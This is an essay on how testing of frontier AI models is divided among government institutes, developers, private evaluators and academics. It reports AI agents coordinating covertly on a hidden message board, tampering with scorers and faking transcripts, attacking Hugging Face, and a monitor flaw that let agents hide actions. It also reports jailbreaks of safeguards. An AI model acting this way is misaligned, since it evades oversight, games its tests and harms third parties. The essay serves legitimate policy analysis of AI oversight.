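A developer can examine its own unreleased models but not its competitors', so its own test results cannot show how safeguards differ between companies. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of tests on models from several companies. UK AISI found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, according to the UK government. The strength of those safeguards differed wildly between companies, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*.

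The report also showed that the time the institute's red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold increase. This is good evidence that the best safeguards had become stronger, but it doesn't measure how long a criminal would need, because the institute's experts are unusually skilled and sometimes have access that a criminal lacks. Some of the improvement may have come from the institute's work with developers, but the figure doesn't separate that from what the companies did themselves.

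Models also became more capable, completing about half of the institute's apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2025, up from less than 9% in 2023. They were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously beyond their ability. These results are a year old, and models have improved a great deal since.

Comparisons like these can show whether an advance is limited to one company. In the spring of 2026, UK AISI ran the same expert-level cyber tasks on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives average pass rates of 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The companies' next best models scored 52.4% and 48.6%. The gap between the two leaders is too small to mean much. Two competitors had reached about the same level within weeks of each other, which matters more for a government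 because it couldn't manage the risk by dealing with only one of them.

UK AISI has also measured how long open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, take to match closed ones. In July 2026, it found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the pattern holds, a government that finds a dangerous ability in a closed model has roughly the length of that gap to prepare before a similar ability becomes available without controls.

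Outsiders other than governments can also make such comparisons. Apollo Research has had early access to models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, and once two models are public, an academic can compare them without anyone's permission. But a fair comparison requires similar access to each model. Apollo couldn't see GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, so it had to use the older GPT-5.5 when comparing how often Astra recognised a test.

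The effects of the *Frontier AI Trends Report* are hard to trace. The institute made no policy recommendations in it. It aimed to give decision-makers better information, which can influence a decision without anyone recording the influence.

### From a test result to a public warning

It is easier to see how test results reach defenders. In early December 2026, UK AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on protecting their computer systems, published a warning alongside the result. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, told organisations to revisit their risk assessments, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

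The NCSC advised organisations to take services off the internet if they don't need to be there, fix security flaws within hours instead of days, and disconnect old systems that they can't monitor or update. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Haigh said that the models' cyber safeguards were off during the test, and that the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. He acknowledged that only the urgency of the advice was new.

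A private company could have produced much of the technical result. SpecterOps, an American security firm, helped UK AISI build the simulated network, and the NCSC helped review its security design. But a private firm that warns of a new danger often sells a product to counter it, and it doesn't have the NCSC's official role. The government's contribution was to connect the test to an agency that organisations already turn to for advice. However, the warning came three months after GPT-6 Astra's release, so it gave defenders no time to prepare before that model came out. It is too early to know how many organisations have acted on the warning.

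### Could cleared contractors do the work?

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, argued in November 2026 that outside testers could not replace government reviews. According to MeriTalk, he thinks they can help developers assess their models but lack the necessary capacity and security clearances. He has a stake in the argument because he had introduced a bill that month to have the National Security Agency review powerful models before release.

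His point about clearances is strongest for nuclear weapons, and probably for biological weapons and the methods of foreign intelligence services. But the government has given clearances to people outside its staff for decades. Private contractors run nearly all of the Energy Department's national laboratories, some of which helped develop Anthropic's nuclear classifier. A company with cleared staff and a secure building could do much of the same testing.

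Most of the other findings didn't obviously require a security clearance. The testers who broke OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards needed skill, time and unusually deep access. UK AISI's simulation of supply-chain attacks needed a good idea and early access to Astra.

The argument about capacity is weaker, because governments seem to be short of capacity too. Some of their tests last only a few days, and the American centre had no permanent head in November 2026. UK AISI already gets help from private firms such as Irregular, which worked with it on how much computing budget a cyber test needs.

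Contractors would bring a different problem, because the same few companies may work for both governments and developers. Irregular has worked with UK AISI and also tests models as a partner of OpenAI. A firm that hopes for more business from a developer has a reason to test that developer's models less rigorously, so a government that relied on contractors would need rules about who else they could work for. It would also need enough experts of its own to choose the questions and judge the answers.

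Officials would still have to do some of the work. In the nuclear case, they had to decide which secrets a private company could see and in what form, which a contractor has no authority to do.

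## What do developers, private evaluators and academics contribute?

A developer can test a model throughout training, long before any outsider sees it. Its staff have the source code and training data, and they can fix a fault and repeat the test without anyone's permission. Outside testers have to ask the developer for early access, code, data, fixes and repeat tests.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra and the outside testers' own posts show who examined the model's hacking skills and behaviour:

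| Tester | What it tested |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Whether Astra would attack off-limits equipment to find an answer, and what it did after a warning or barrier stopped it |
| Irregular | How often Astra succeeded in long cyberattack scenarios |
| UK AISI | Whether Astra would attack other people's software when a simulated internet gave it the chance |
| Apollo Research | Whether Astra would behave deceptively, for example by falsifying data |

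OpenAI and two of the outside groups all examined behaviour, but Apollo had three days, while OpenAI's staff could repeat a test whenever the model changed.

The developer also decides how serious a result is. On 27 June 2026, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity during an evaluation. Staff traced it to AI agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. They decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Two weeks later, agents in OpenAI's cyber tests used another such board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face. Stopping the June evaluation might not have prevented the attack, but the people who made the decision worked for a company with an interest in avoiding delays.

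Companies publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will identify and manage catastrophic risks, and California requires large developers to do so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, scores twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. The scores measure written commitments, so a company may do more or less than its framework promises. Companies also revise their frameworks often, so the 2025 scores may be out of date.

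The frameworks leave developers free to decide when to involve outsiders. Anthropic's 2026 policy, for example, provides for evaluations by external parties "as appropriate".

### Private evaluators

Private evaluators often specialise. Apollo Research looks for models that secretly work against their developers' intentions, and SecureBio concentrates on biological risks. A developer can hire people with the same skills, but an evaluator that works with several companies can reuse its methods and apply lessons from one company's mistakes to the others.

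Evaluators have usually tested a model through an online interface shortly before its release. They depend on the developer for access, and commercial evaluators may also depend on it for income. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR, a nonprofit, doesn't take payment for its independent assessments, although it accepts free use of the developer's models for them.

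An evaluator that refuses payment still depends on developers for access. If it embarrasses a developer, that developer may not invite it back, and other developers may decide not to invite any evaluators. METR acknowledged this pressure after its investigation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to study how its agents behaved during the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows in unusual detail what evaluators can learn from inside a developer.

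Two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. On the first two, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that this set might be incomplete, OpenAI gave them a broader one, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. In total they examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

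The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which they had to break into software and retrieve a flag. Faults in the test made some tasks impossible. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

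Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flags without breaking into anything. They didn't submit them because they thought the automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. Some agents therefore tried to tamper with their records or with the scorer, and others attacked Hugging Face. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Better protection of the answers alone might therefore not have removed the reason for the attack.

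METR's access had important gaps:

- It couldn't question the internal model behind about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had shut the model down after the incident. OpenAI's own researchers couldn't use it either.
- It couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly and had to ask for data.
- Its agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether the safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion had gone, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate.
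- It didn't examine the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure.

The investigators also had far too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These copies made mistakes and sometimes described malicious behaviour too charitably. METR found no case of a copy lying, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed.

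OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed only 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR stood by its findings but acknowledged that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders had "impacted judgment calls" during drafting.

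OpenAI got other help with some of the excluded questions. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the security company CrowdStrike and other advisers validated key findings and helped identify improvements. METR hadn't seen that report before publication and couldn't vouch for it. Even an independent investigation with ample data can therefore leave the developer as the main source on whether it has fixed the problem.

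### The argument for embedded assessments

The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. A government or private evaluator that tested only models awaiting release would not have tested it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses the attack to argue that evaluators need to work inside companies. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to do such work itself.

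In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get access to a developer's systems, staff and documents similar to that of its employees, usually while working in its offices. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, argue that evaluators need this access because many dangers depend on how a company uses its models. For example, the same agent may be harmless or dangerous depending on its permissions. Evaluators who receive only a copy of the model can't tell which permissions it has at the company, or whether anyone reads the alerts it triggers.

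METR had tried the idea at Anthropic in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents, and found that changing a single setting could cause the system to misclassify an agent's activity, making monitoring much less likely. METR judged the flaw very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so an equally skilled evaluator with access only to the finished model would probably have missed it.

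Working on site can also be safer for the developer. Remote access means sending login details over the internet, and an attacker who stole them from a careless evaluator might reach the model. On site, the developer can provide the computers and control what leaves the building.

Charnock and colleagues recommend starting with three areas:

- **Monitoring of internal agents.** Evaluators would check whether monitors cover the agents' important actions, whether they recognise harmful ones, and whether staff respond properly to the warnings.
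- **Security controls and permissions.** Evaluators would examine what the company prevents its agents from doing, and try to get an agent past those limits.
- **Alignment.** Evaluators would look for behaviour such as deception at every stage of a model's life, and judge whether the company's methods of preventing it are likely to work on more capable models.

Evaluators would work continuously, see what employees in similar jobs see, and publish a detailed report at least every three months. The company could redact sensitive information, but it couldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. The evaluators would say whether any redaction affected their conclusions. A named senior employee would have to respond to the findings, and serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. As the practice matures,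 a government body would receive especially serious concerns that the company had failed to address.

Developers have reasons to hesitate over embedded assessments. Evaluators might overhear trade secrets and later take a job with a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period, and point out that some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they have supervised. A written report may also become evidence in court. A federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. If embedded assessments stay voluntary, only the developers that agree to them take on this risk.

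One proposed remedy would weaken the scheme. Charnock and colleagues mention exit clauses that could let a developer withdraw from an assessment before the findings come out. These might persuade a nervous company to take part, but the company could then leave when the findings were worst, so the public would learn little from the assessment.

There are also few organisations qualified to do this work, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that it may take staff away from pre-deployment testing and research.

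### What Anthropic and OpenAI have delivered

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators whether or not its competitors did. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised independent evaluators employee-like access. According to a Reuters story published by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, both companies wanted significant control over what the evaluators could publish because they worried about trade secrets.

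Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team this access. NDTV reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, though it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question.

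Anthropic's other outside evaluators have fewer rights than METR. The company is developing three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. SecureBio is in the lowest, where evaluators study a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an Accenture-owned AI business that earlier helped the UK institute test safeguards.

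In a small pilot from 21 July to 11 August, one researcher each from METR and Redwood worked inside OpenAI to examine how it monitors agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told the researchers that it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary, and the evaluators had agreed not to independently disclose what OpenAI redacted.

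On 16 November, OpenAI announced a first phase of embedded assessments with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. METR will run two assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish its findings.

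Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will study whether models try to undermine the methods for controlling them or their successors. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), this includes whether training rewards such behaviour and whether it occurs when OpenAI uses the models internally. Apollo may publicly explain the limits OpenAI put on the work, which the METR and Redwood researchers couldn't fully do after the summer trial.

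Critics said these arrangements fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must inform OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. An employee with a complaint about management might not want to speak on those terms. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

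In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thought OpenAI had chosen credible partners and valuable subjects, but he too concluded that it hadn't kept Altman's promise. He noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord of September 2026, without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge.

The criticism seems fair. METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes close to what Charnock and colleagues recommend on access and publication. OpenAI has agreed to narrower projects, though they cover important subjects and include unreleased models. By the end of November, neither programme had been running long enough to show whether the company would act on a finding that threatened a launch. Both companies also chose their own evaluators.

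### Academics

Academics usually choose their own questions and publish their methods, so others can check the work. They rarely see a model before the public does, so their work is a poor basis for deciding whether to release a particular model, but it can improve how everyone else tests.

Researchers who study AI agents can find problems that a simple test misses because it checks only the final answer. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran agents more than 21,000 times on nine sets of tasks and used language models to help inspect the records. Some agents had searched online for the test instead of solving the problem. Others had misused credit cards while booking flights. A correct answer would have overstated the first group's ability, and a completed booking could have hidden the misuse.

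The Hugging Face case supports this conclusion. METR understood that OpenAI's scorer did not in fact read the transcripts, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had worked out. But reading the transcripts isn't always enough. In about 7% of those METR examined, agents had faked part of the record so that they appeared to run one command while running another. All the fakes METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but more careful ones might not be.

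Academics also study effects on society that government testers leave out, such as bias, which is no longer part of the UK institute's remit. These harms may appear only after many people have used a product, so a week of testing before release would probably miss them.

Researchers who test a model's safeguards without an invitation may lose their accounts or face legal action, because companies' terms of use commonly forbid attempts to get around those safeguards. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, proposed that companies promise not to sue people who test in good faith and report flaws responsibly (a legal safe harbour), and not to suspend their accounts for doing so (a technical safe harbour). Universities or other independent bodies could help decide who qualifies, so that a company couldn't easily shut out its critics.

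By early 2024, companies had granted only part of this protection. Several companies protected researchers who looked for ordinary security flaws, such as a way to steal customers' data, but offered less protection to those who tested whether a model would give dangerous or biased answers. OpenAI had extended its legal protection to academic research on model safety, though the exact scope was unclear. Even a full safe harbour would leave most academics waiting for the public release, because it protects people who test a model they can already use and doesn't oblige a company to give them early access to a new one.

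## Which tests should be assigned to whom?

Several organisations can share one test, because testing a model involves four jobs:

- Someone designs the test. They choose a danger, work out what a model would have to do to contribute to it, and write the tasks and the marking guide.
- Someone runs it, which means setting up the model, bringing out its full ability and recording what it does.
- Someone interprets the result and judges what it means for the danger outside the test.
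- Someone decides what follows. They might release the model, delay it, strengthen its safeguards or warn the public.

For example, when Anthropic and the US nuclear weapons agency, the NNSA, tested the company's nuclear classifier, both contributed to the design. Anthropic ran the test, the NNSA checked the results, and Anthropic decided to use the classifier.

The jobs need different skills. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research distinguishes between generating facts, for example by attacking a model's safeguards, and analysing evidence, for example by reviewing a company's report on the risks of its own model. He doubts that one organisation should do both. He expects outsiders to generate only a small share of the relevant facts, so whoever makes the overall assessment will mostly weigh facts that the company reported. Someone who is good at breaking into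 computers may not be good at weighing that evidence.

However, it is hard to separate the jobs completely. The US institute gave OpenAI's o1 ten attempts at each cyber challenge, and anyone interpreting the score without knowing this would overestimate the model's reliability. Designing and running a test can also overlap. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that some methods of bringing out a model's abilities take repeated trial and error on that model. In those cases, the designer needs as much access as the tester.

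Deciding how to act on test results takes authority as well as skill, and the British and American institutes have no authority over a model's release. The essay *why ai evaluation regimes are bad* argues that outside tests make sense only if governments forbid companies to release dangerous models. Its author knew of no case in which an outside evaluation had blocked, delayed or constrained a model before its release. OpenAI changed GPT-5's biological safeguards after UK AISI attacked them, which is at least a partial counterexample, but it made those changes voluntarily.

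### Who should design a test?

Thurnherr and colleagues deal mainly with design. Their co-authors include staff of UK AISI, Apollo Research and SecureBio, all of which could gain or lose work depending on who gets the job. They describe four ways to develop an evaluation:

- A public testing institute does everything itself. This protects secrets and keeps companies at a distance, but it is expensive and does little to help other evaluators develop.
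- The institute hires outside experts and develops the test with them. It gains specialised skills and can still use classified information, at the cost of more coordination.
- A public body, foundation or AI company gives grants to outsiders, who work independently. They can experiment and repeat each other's work, but the public body has less control over quality.
- AI companies develop tests themselves, either voluntarily or because a government requires it. They have the expertise and the models, and an interest in a test that makes their product look safe.

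The choice depends on the danger and on the method. The paper's abstract mentions nine criteria, but the section that explains them lists eight. Four concern the danger:

- *Expertise in the danger:* who knows enough about viruses, for example, to write good questions?
- *Secrecy:* does the designer need classified information?
- *Urgency:* could the harm come soon, before anyone has an adequate test?
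- *Incentives:* how strongly does the designer want to prevent this harm?

The other four concern the method:

- *Access:* how much of the model must the designer see?
- *Cost:* who can pay for the data, experts and computing?
- *Technical skill:* who knows how to prompt models or study their inner workings?
- *Ease of checking:* could a public body tell whether someone else's test works?

A government would first use these criteria to rule out anyone who couldn't develop the test. It would then ask which of the remaining candidates would be fastest or most efficient, and which were independent enough given the seriousness of the danger. If the best candidate had a conflict of interest, the government would also ask whether and how soon it could detect a faulty test.

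The criteria have no weights, so two officials could apply them honestly and reach different answers. Thurnherr and colleagues acknowledge that their framework isn't detailed enough for every decision. They also warn against exaggerating the need for secrecy. Many tests of biological risk need no security clearance, because they use harmless substitutes such as problems in ordinary laboratory work.

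### Lessons from nine other industries

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) ask who should design audits and who should carry them out. They compare nine auditing systems, eight in the United States and one in the European Union, in fields including aviation, medical devices, accounting and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. They use "audit" broadly, to cover tests of an AI model and inspections of the company that made it.

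The proposal has three steps. A government first asks how critical an audit is. An audit is more critical if the risks are severe or poorly understood, if the auditor needs sensitive information, or if a company's claims are expensive to check. For critical audits, the auditor's independence matters most. The government next considers efficiency, meaning who has the staff, skills and access to do the work, or could build them up. A large number of audits is a reason to use private firms, because a public body usually can't expand as quickly. Finally, the government chooses between a public body, a private auditor that it appoints, a private auditor that the company chooses, and the company's own staff.

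Stein and colleagues want public bodies to take part directly in AI model tests that concern critical risks such as threats to national security, need grey-box or white-box access, and involve sensitive information. Specialists appointed by the government could help. The number of these tests might be manageable, because only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced models.

Stein and colleagues would leave three other kinds of work to a private market under public supervision: audits of how a company manages risk, most audits of its security, and some black-box tests, such as standard sets of questions. The government would accredit auditors, set quality standards for them and impose consequences on those that failed to meet the standards. The August 2025 revision of the paper kept these recommendations.

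They estimate that a public body would need hundreds of audit staff in a jurisdiction as large as the United States, if AI risks remain high and a few companies still dominate the industry. Part of the evidence is the number of people who do similar work for other US agencies:

| Industry | Public audit staff | Equivalent for AI, adjusted for industry size |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
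| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Cybersecurity of the power grid | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Credit ratings | 30 | Under 30 |
| Radio devices | Under 30 | Under 30 |
| Accounting | Under 30 | Under 30 |

Stein and colleagues adjusted for industry size by dividing each agency's audit staff by the revenue of the industry it audits, then multiplying the result by $25 billion, their figure for US generative AI revenue in 2024. Aviation had about 29 audit staff per billion dollars of revenue, which gives roughly 720 for AI.

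This is a crude method, as they admit. If AI revenue doubled, the estimate would double too, even if developers released no more models than before. The accounting figure is also misleading, because it counts two employees of the US Securities and Exchange Commission who handle the appointments and budget of a separate auditing regulator, but leaves out that regulator's own staff. A supervised private market may therefore need many more public supervisors than the table suggests.

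A second estimate came from a 2024 survey of 11 people at AI companies, regulators, universities and nonprofits. They estimated that within one to three years, expert red-teaming of a single high-risk model would take 10 to 100 people working for a month. UK AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. To do even the lowest estimated amount of work in that time, it would need about 70 people working at once, and some experiments can't start until others have finished.

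The American centre is far smaller than this. It gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press. Stein and colleagues put AI engineers' salaries at $150,000 or more. At the low end of that range, the centre's whole budget would pay for 66 engineers and leave almost nothing for computers.

The comparison with other industries has a more basic limit, because Stein and colleagues recorded who does the audits but didn't measure how well the audits work. They found that public bodies do more of the auditing when risks are high and information is sensitive. Governments may have had good reasons for that pattern, but politics and history also shaped it, so it doesn't prove that the same division of work would make AI safer.

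### Where the two proposals agree and conflict

Both proposals assign public bodies the tests that combine severe danger, secret information and deep access to a model. Both also want a market of private evaluators, with governments responsible for its quality. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent papers would be, because Robert Trager, Merlin Stein and Amin Oueslati worked on both, and the later paper adapts the earlier one's framework.

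Two papers give different advice when a danger is both severe and urgent. Stein and colleagues put the tester's independence first for severe risks. Thurnherr and colleagues would give urgent work to whoever can do it fastest, which may well be the company that made the model. A government could use the company's test at once and replace it later with one from an independent body, although neither paper describes this.

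The proposals also differ on how far to trust developers. Thurnherr and colleagues would consider requiring companies to develop some tests of biological and cyber risks if a public body could verify the tests. Stein and colleagues are stricter about who carries out an audit. They would let a company choose its own outside auditor only if the risks were well understood and the procedure was standard. A government could follow both proposals by letting a company write a test and having someone else run it.

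Proposals also differ in emphasis on how to spend public money. Stein and colleagues want a large public institute that learns by doing audits itself. Thurnherr and colleagues worry that budget cuts could turn such an institute into a single point of failure, so they would use grants to build up other evaluators. That worry seems reasonable given the size of the American centre's budget.

### Assigning five tests

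In the table below, the author applies the published criteria to five tests. Neither group of researchers has endorsed the table, which covers the first three jobs. Under the current voluntary arrangements, the developer decides what to do about the results, except that an employer decides whether to use an AI system for hiring.

| Test | Who designs it | Who runs it | Who interprets it |
|---|---|---|---|
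| Help with a biological weapon | Public body for secret material, outsiders with public grants for the rest | The same division | Public body |
| Cyber range | Public body with private contractors | Public body | Public body with a cyber defence agency |
| Resistance of safeguards to attack | Developers, private evaluators and public body separately | All three | Public body for weapons, private evaluators for other misuse |
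| Bias in hiring decisions | Academics and nonprofits with public grants | Private auditors at the employer | Employment regulator |
| Monitoring of agents inside the company | Private evaluators working at the company | The same evaluators | The evaluators, with a public body reviewing their full report |

**Help with a biological weapon.** Thurnherr and colleagues consider two versions of this test. In the first, testers with deep access to a model try to get detailed instructions for an advanced weapon. Thurnherr and colleagues assign this version to public bodies, because designing it could require classified information and officials may be the only people who can recognise a correct answer. The second is a human uplift study on unclassified tasks that would also be useful to someone making a weapon. Few people are good at designing such studies, but the work doesn't require classified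 information or special access to the model, so Thurnherr and colleagues would fund several outside groups to do it, and perhaps require companies to develop tests too.

The criteria don't settle who should see the results. A study can begin with public information and still produce a dangerous document, such as a list of the steps where a model helps most, so the table assigns a public body to interpret both versions. But if that body kept everything secret, other scientists couldn't check its judgement.

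**Cyber range.** The two papers seem to lead to different answers about who should do this test. The closest example in Thurnherr and colleagues is a black-box test of cyber misuse, which they would pay outsiders to develop because there is plenty of expertise outside government and most of the information isn't secret. Stein and colleagues group tests that give a model extensive tools with those that need grey-box or white-box access, which suggests assigning them to a public body. A cyber range fits both descriptions because the tester doesn't need to see the model's inner workings but does give it many tools and a long time to use them.

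Developing cyber ranges jointly is a sensible compromise. UK AISI built its hardest range with the security company SpecterOps and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). A public body should run at least one range that developers haven't seen, so that nobody can train a model on it. Developers can still use their own ranges during training. Interpreting the result requires knowing how well real organisations defend themselves, and an agency such as the NCSC is more likely to know this than a developer.

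**Resistance of safeguards to attack.** A developer's conflict of interest matters here mainly when it reports that nobody could break its safeguards, because the public has to trust that the attackers were skilled and tried hard. If the developer reports a successful attack, anyone with access can repeat it to confirm the result. By the criterion of ease of checking, almost anyone can therefore report a successful attack, but a finding that safeguards held should come from an independent tester.

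Attackers also constantly find new methods, so a single test before release isn't enough. The need for repeated testing favours private firms, which can expand faster than a public body. But the most productive tests in 2025 relied on deep access, including access to unreleased safeguards, which favours a public body under the three-step logic. Stein and colleagues don't explain which consideration should take priority when a test is both sensitive and frequent. The table assigns the attacks to everyone and reserves the final judgement on weapons for government, because judging whether some of the answers that get past the safeguards are dangerous requires secret knowledge.

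Social scientists outside government are well placed to test for bias in hiring decisions, because they have the skills and the work requires no classified information. A simple test needs only black-box access. Researchers submit pairs of job applications that are identical except for something like the applicant's name or sex, and compare the model's recommendations. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy lists biased decisions among the risks for which it considers outside evaluation crucial, because outsiders are independent of the company and bring more varied expertise. The government testing institutes are poor candidates, since bias is outside the UK institute's remit and the American centre concentrates on national security.

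Testing the model before release would still miss much of the problem, because an employer may add its own instructions, connect the model to old hiring data or reject everyone below a certain score. Someone has to test the finished system where the employer uses it, but Stein and colleagues deliberately left audits of finished products out of their framework. An employment regulator has the best claim to interpret the results, but it may lack qualified staff. A 2019 study by Van Loo, which Stein and colleagues reproduce in part, compared the number of lawyers at US agencies with the number of staff who monitor companies. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law against discrimination at work, had no monitoring staff in that comparison.

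Tests of how a company monitors its internal AI agents are the hardest to assign. They could count as security audits, which Stein and colleagues would usually leave to private firms. But they also involve a severe and uncertain risk, deep access, and information that could help an attacker or an AI agent avoid the monitors, which are all reasons for a public body to do the work. However, Shlegeris classes an earlier attack on Anthropic's monitors as hard to compare across developers, so a public body would lose one of its usual advantages.

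The table assigns this work to private evaluators mainly because they already do it. METR has employee-level access at Anthropic, and no government institute has announced similar access. A public body should at least be able to read the unredacted report, because the company chooses the evaluators and can redact the report before publishing it. If a government institute later had enough staff to work inside companies, the criteria would support giving it the most sensitive part of this test.

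### What is left for government?

Logan Koepke of Upturn told the Associated Press in November 2026 that government evaluators have an "unclear mission" if the largest companies are also encouraged to test their own models or hire outsiders. His objection has become stronger as private evaluators have gained access. METR can spend months inside Anthropic, so a government institute that gets the finished model for a week may have little to add.

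Governments still have work to do where private auditors do most of the testing. In the United States, private auditors collect and judge the evidence on whether radio devices meet the rules, and the government oversees the auditors. Stein and colleagues estimate that this oversight takes only about eight public employees, because the risks are low and the tests are standard. Overseeing private evaluators of AI would be much harder, and governments would also have to run secret tests of weapons knowledge.

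Some government tasks become more important as companies hire more evaluators. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that a public body could negotiate access on an evaluator's behalf, to make the evaluator less dependent on the company it tests. This would also let officials see the contract terms and whether the tests cover the right dangers. The public body could accredit evaluators after reviewing how they are run. It might even accept some of their legal liability for a few years, so that small organisations could afford to enter the field.

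This reply shows that government could have a clear role, but Koepke was talking about its current role. The Associated Press reported that the Trump administration hadn't explained how it would monitor the safety pact that AI companies signed in September 2026. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the agency that failing to define the government's role weakens independent checks on AI. Accreditation would also achieve little under a purely voluntary system, because a company could hire an unaccredited evaluator.

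### Could AI companies certify themselves, as aircraft makers partly do?

A government could combine its authority with a company's knowledge, as in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs but lets approved employees of the manufacturer do many of the checks on its behalf. An AI developer's staff could similarly run tests for a government with too few testers of its own.

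The example shows that a government can delegate one job and keep the others. The FAA still sets the requirements and issues the certificate. Of the nine systems Stein and colleagues compared, only nuclear cybersecurity had more public involvement than aviation. Delegation also means the FAA needs staff to oversee manufacturers and the people and organisations that act for it.

According to Stein and colleagues, public bodies in aviation and several other industries learned from years of access to companies' information. This let them write more standardized guidelines, and over time private auditors took over some of the work. A government that delegated AI tests now would do so without those years of learning what a good test looks like.

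Even with that experience, delegation can fail badly. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and congressional investigators later criticised the FAA for delegating too much of the certification to Boeing.

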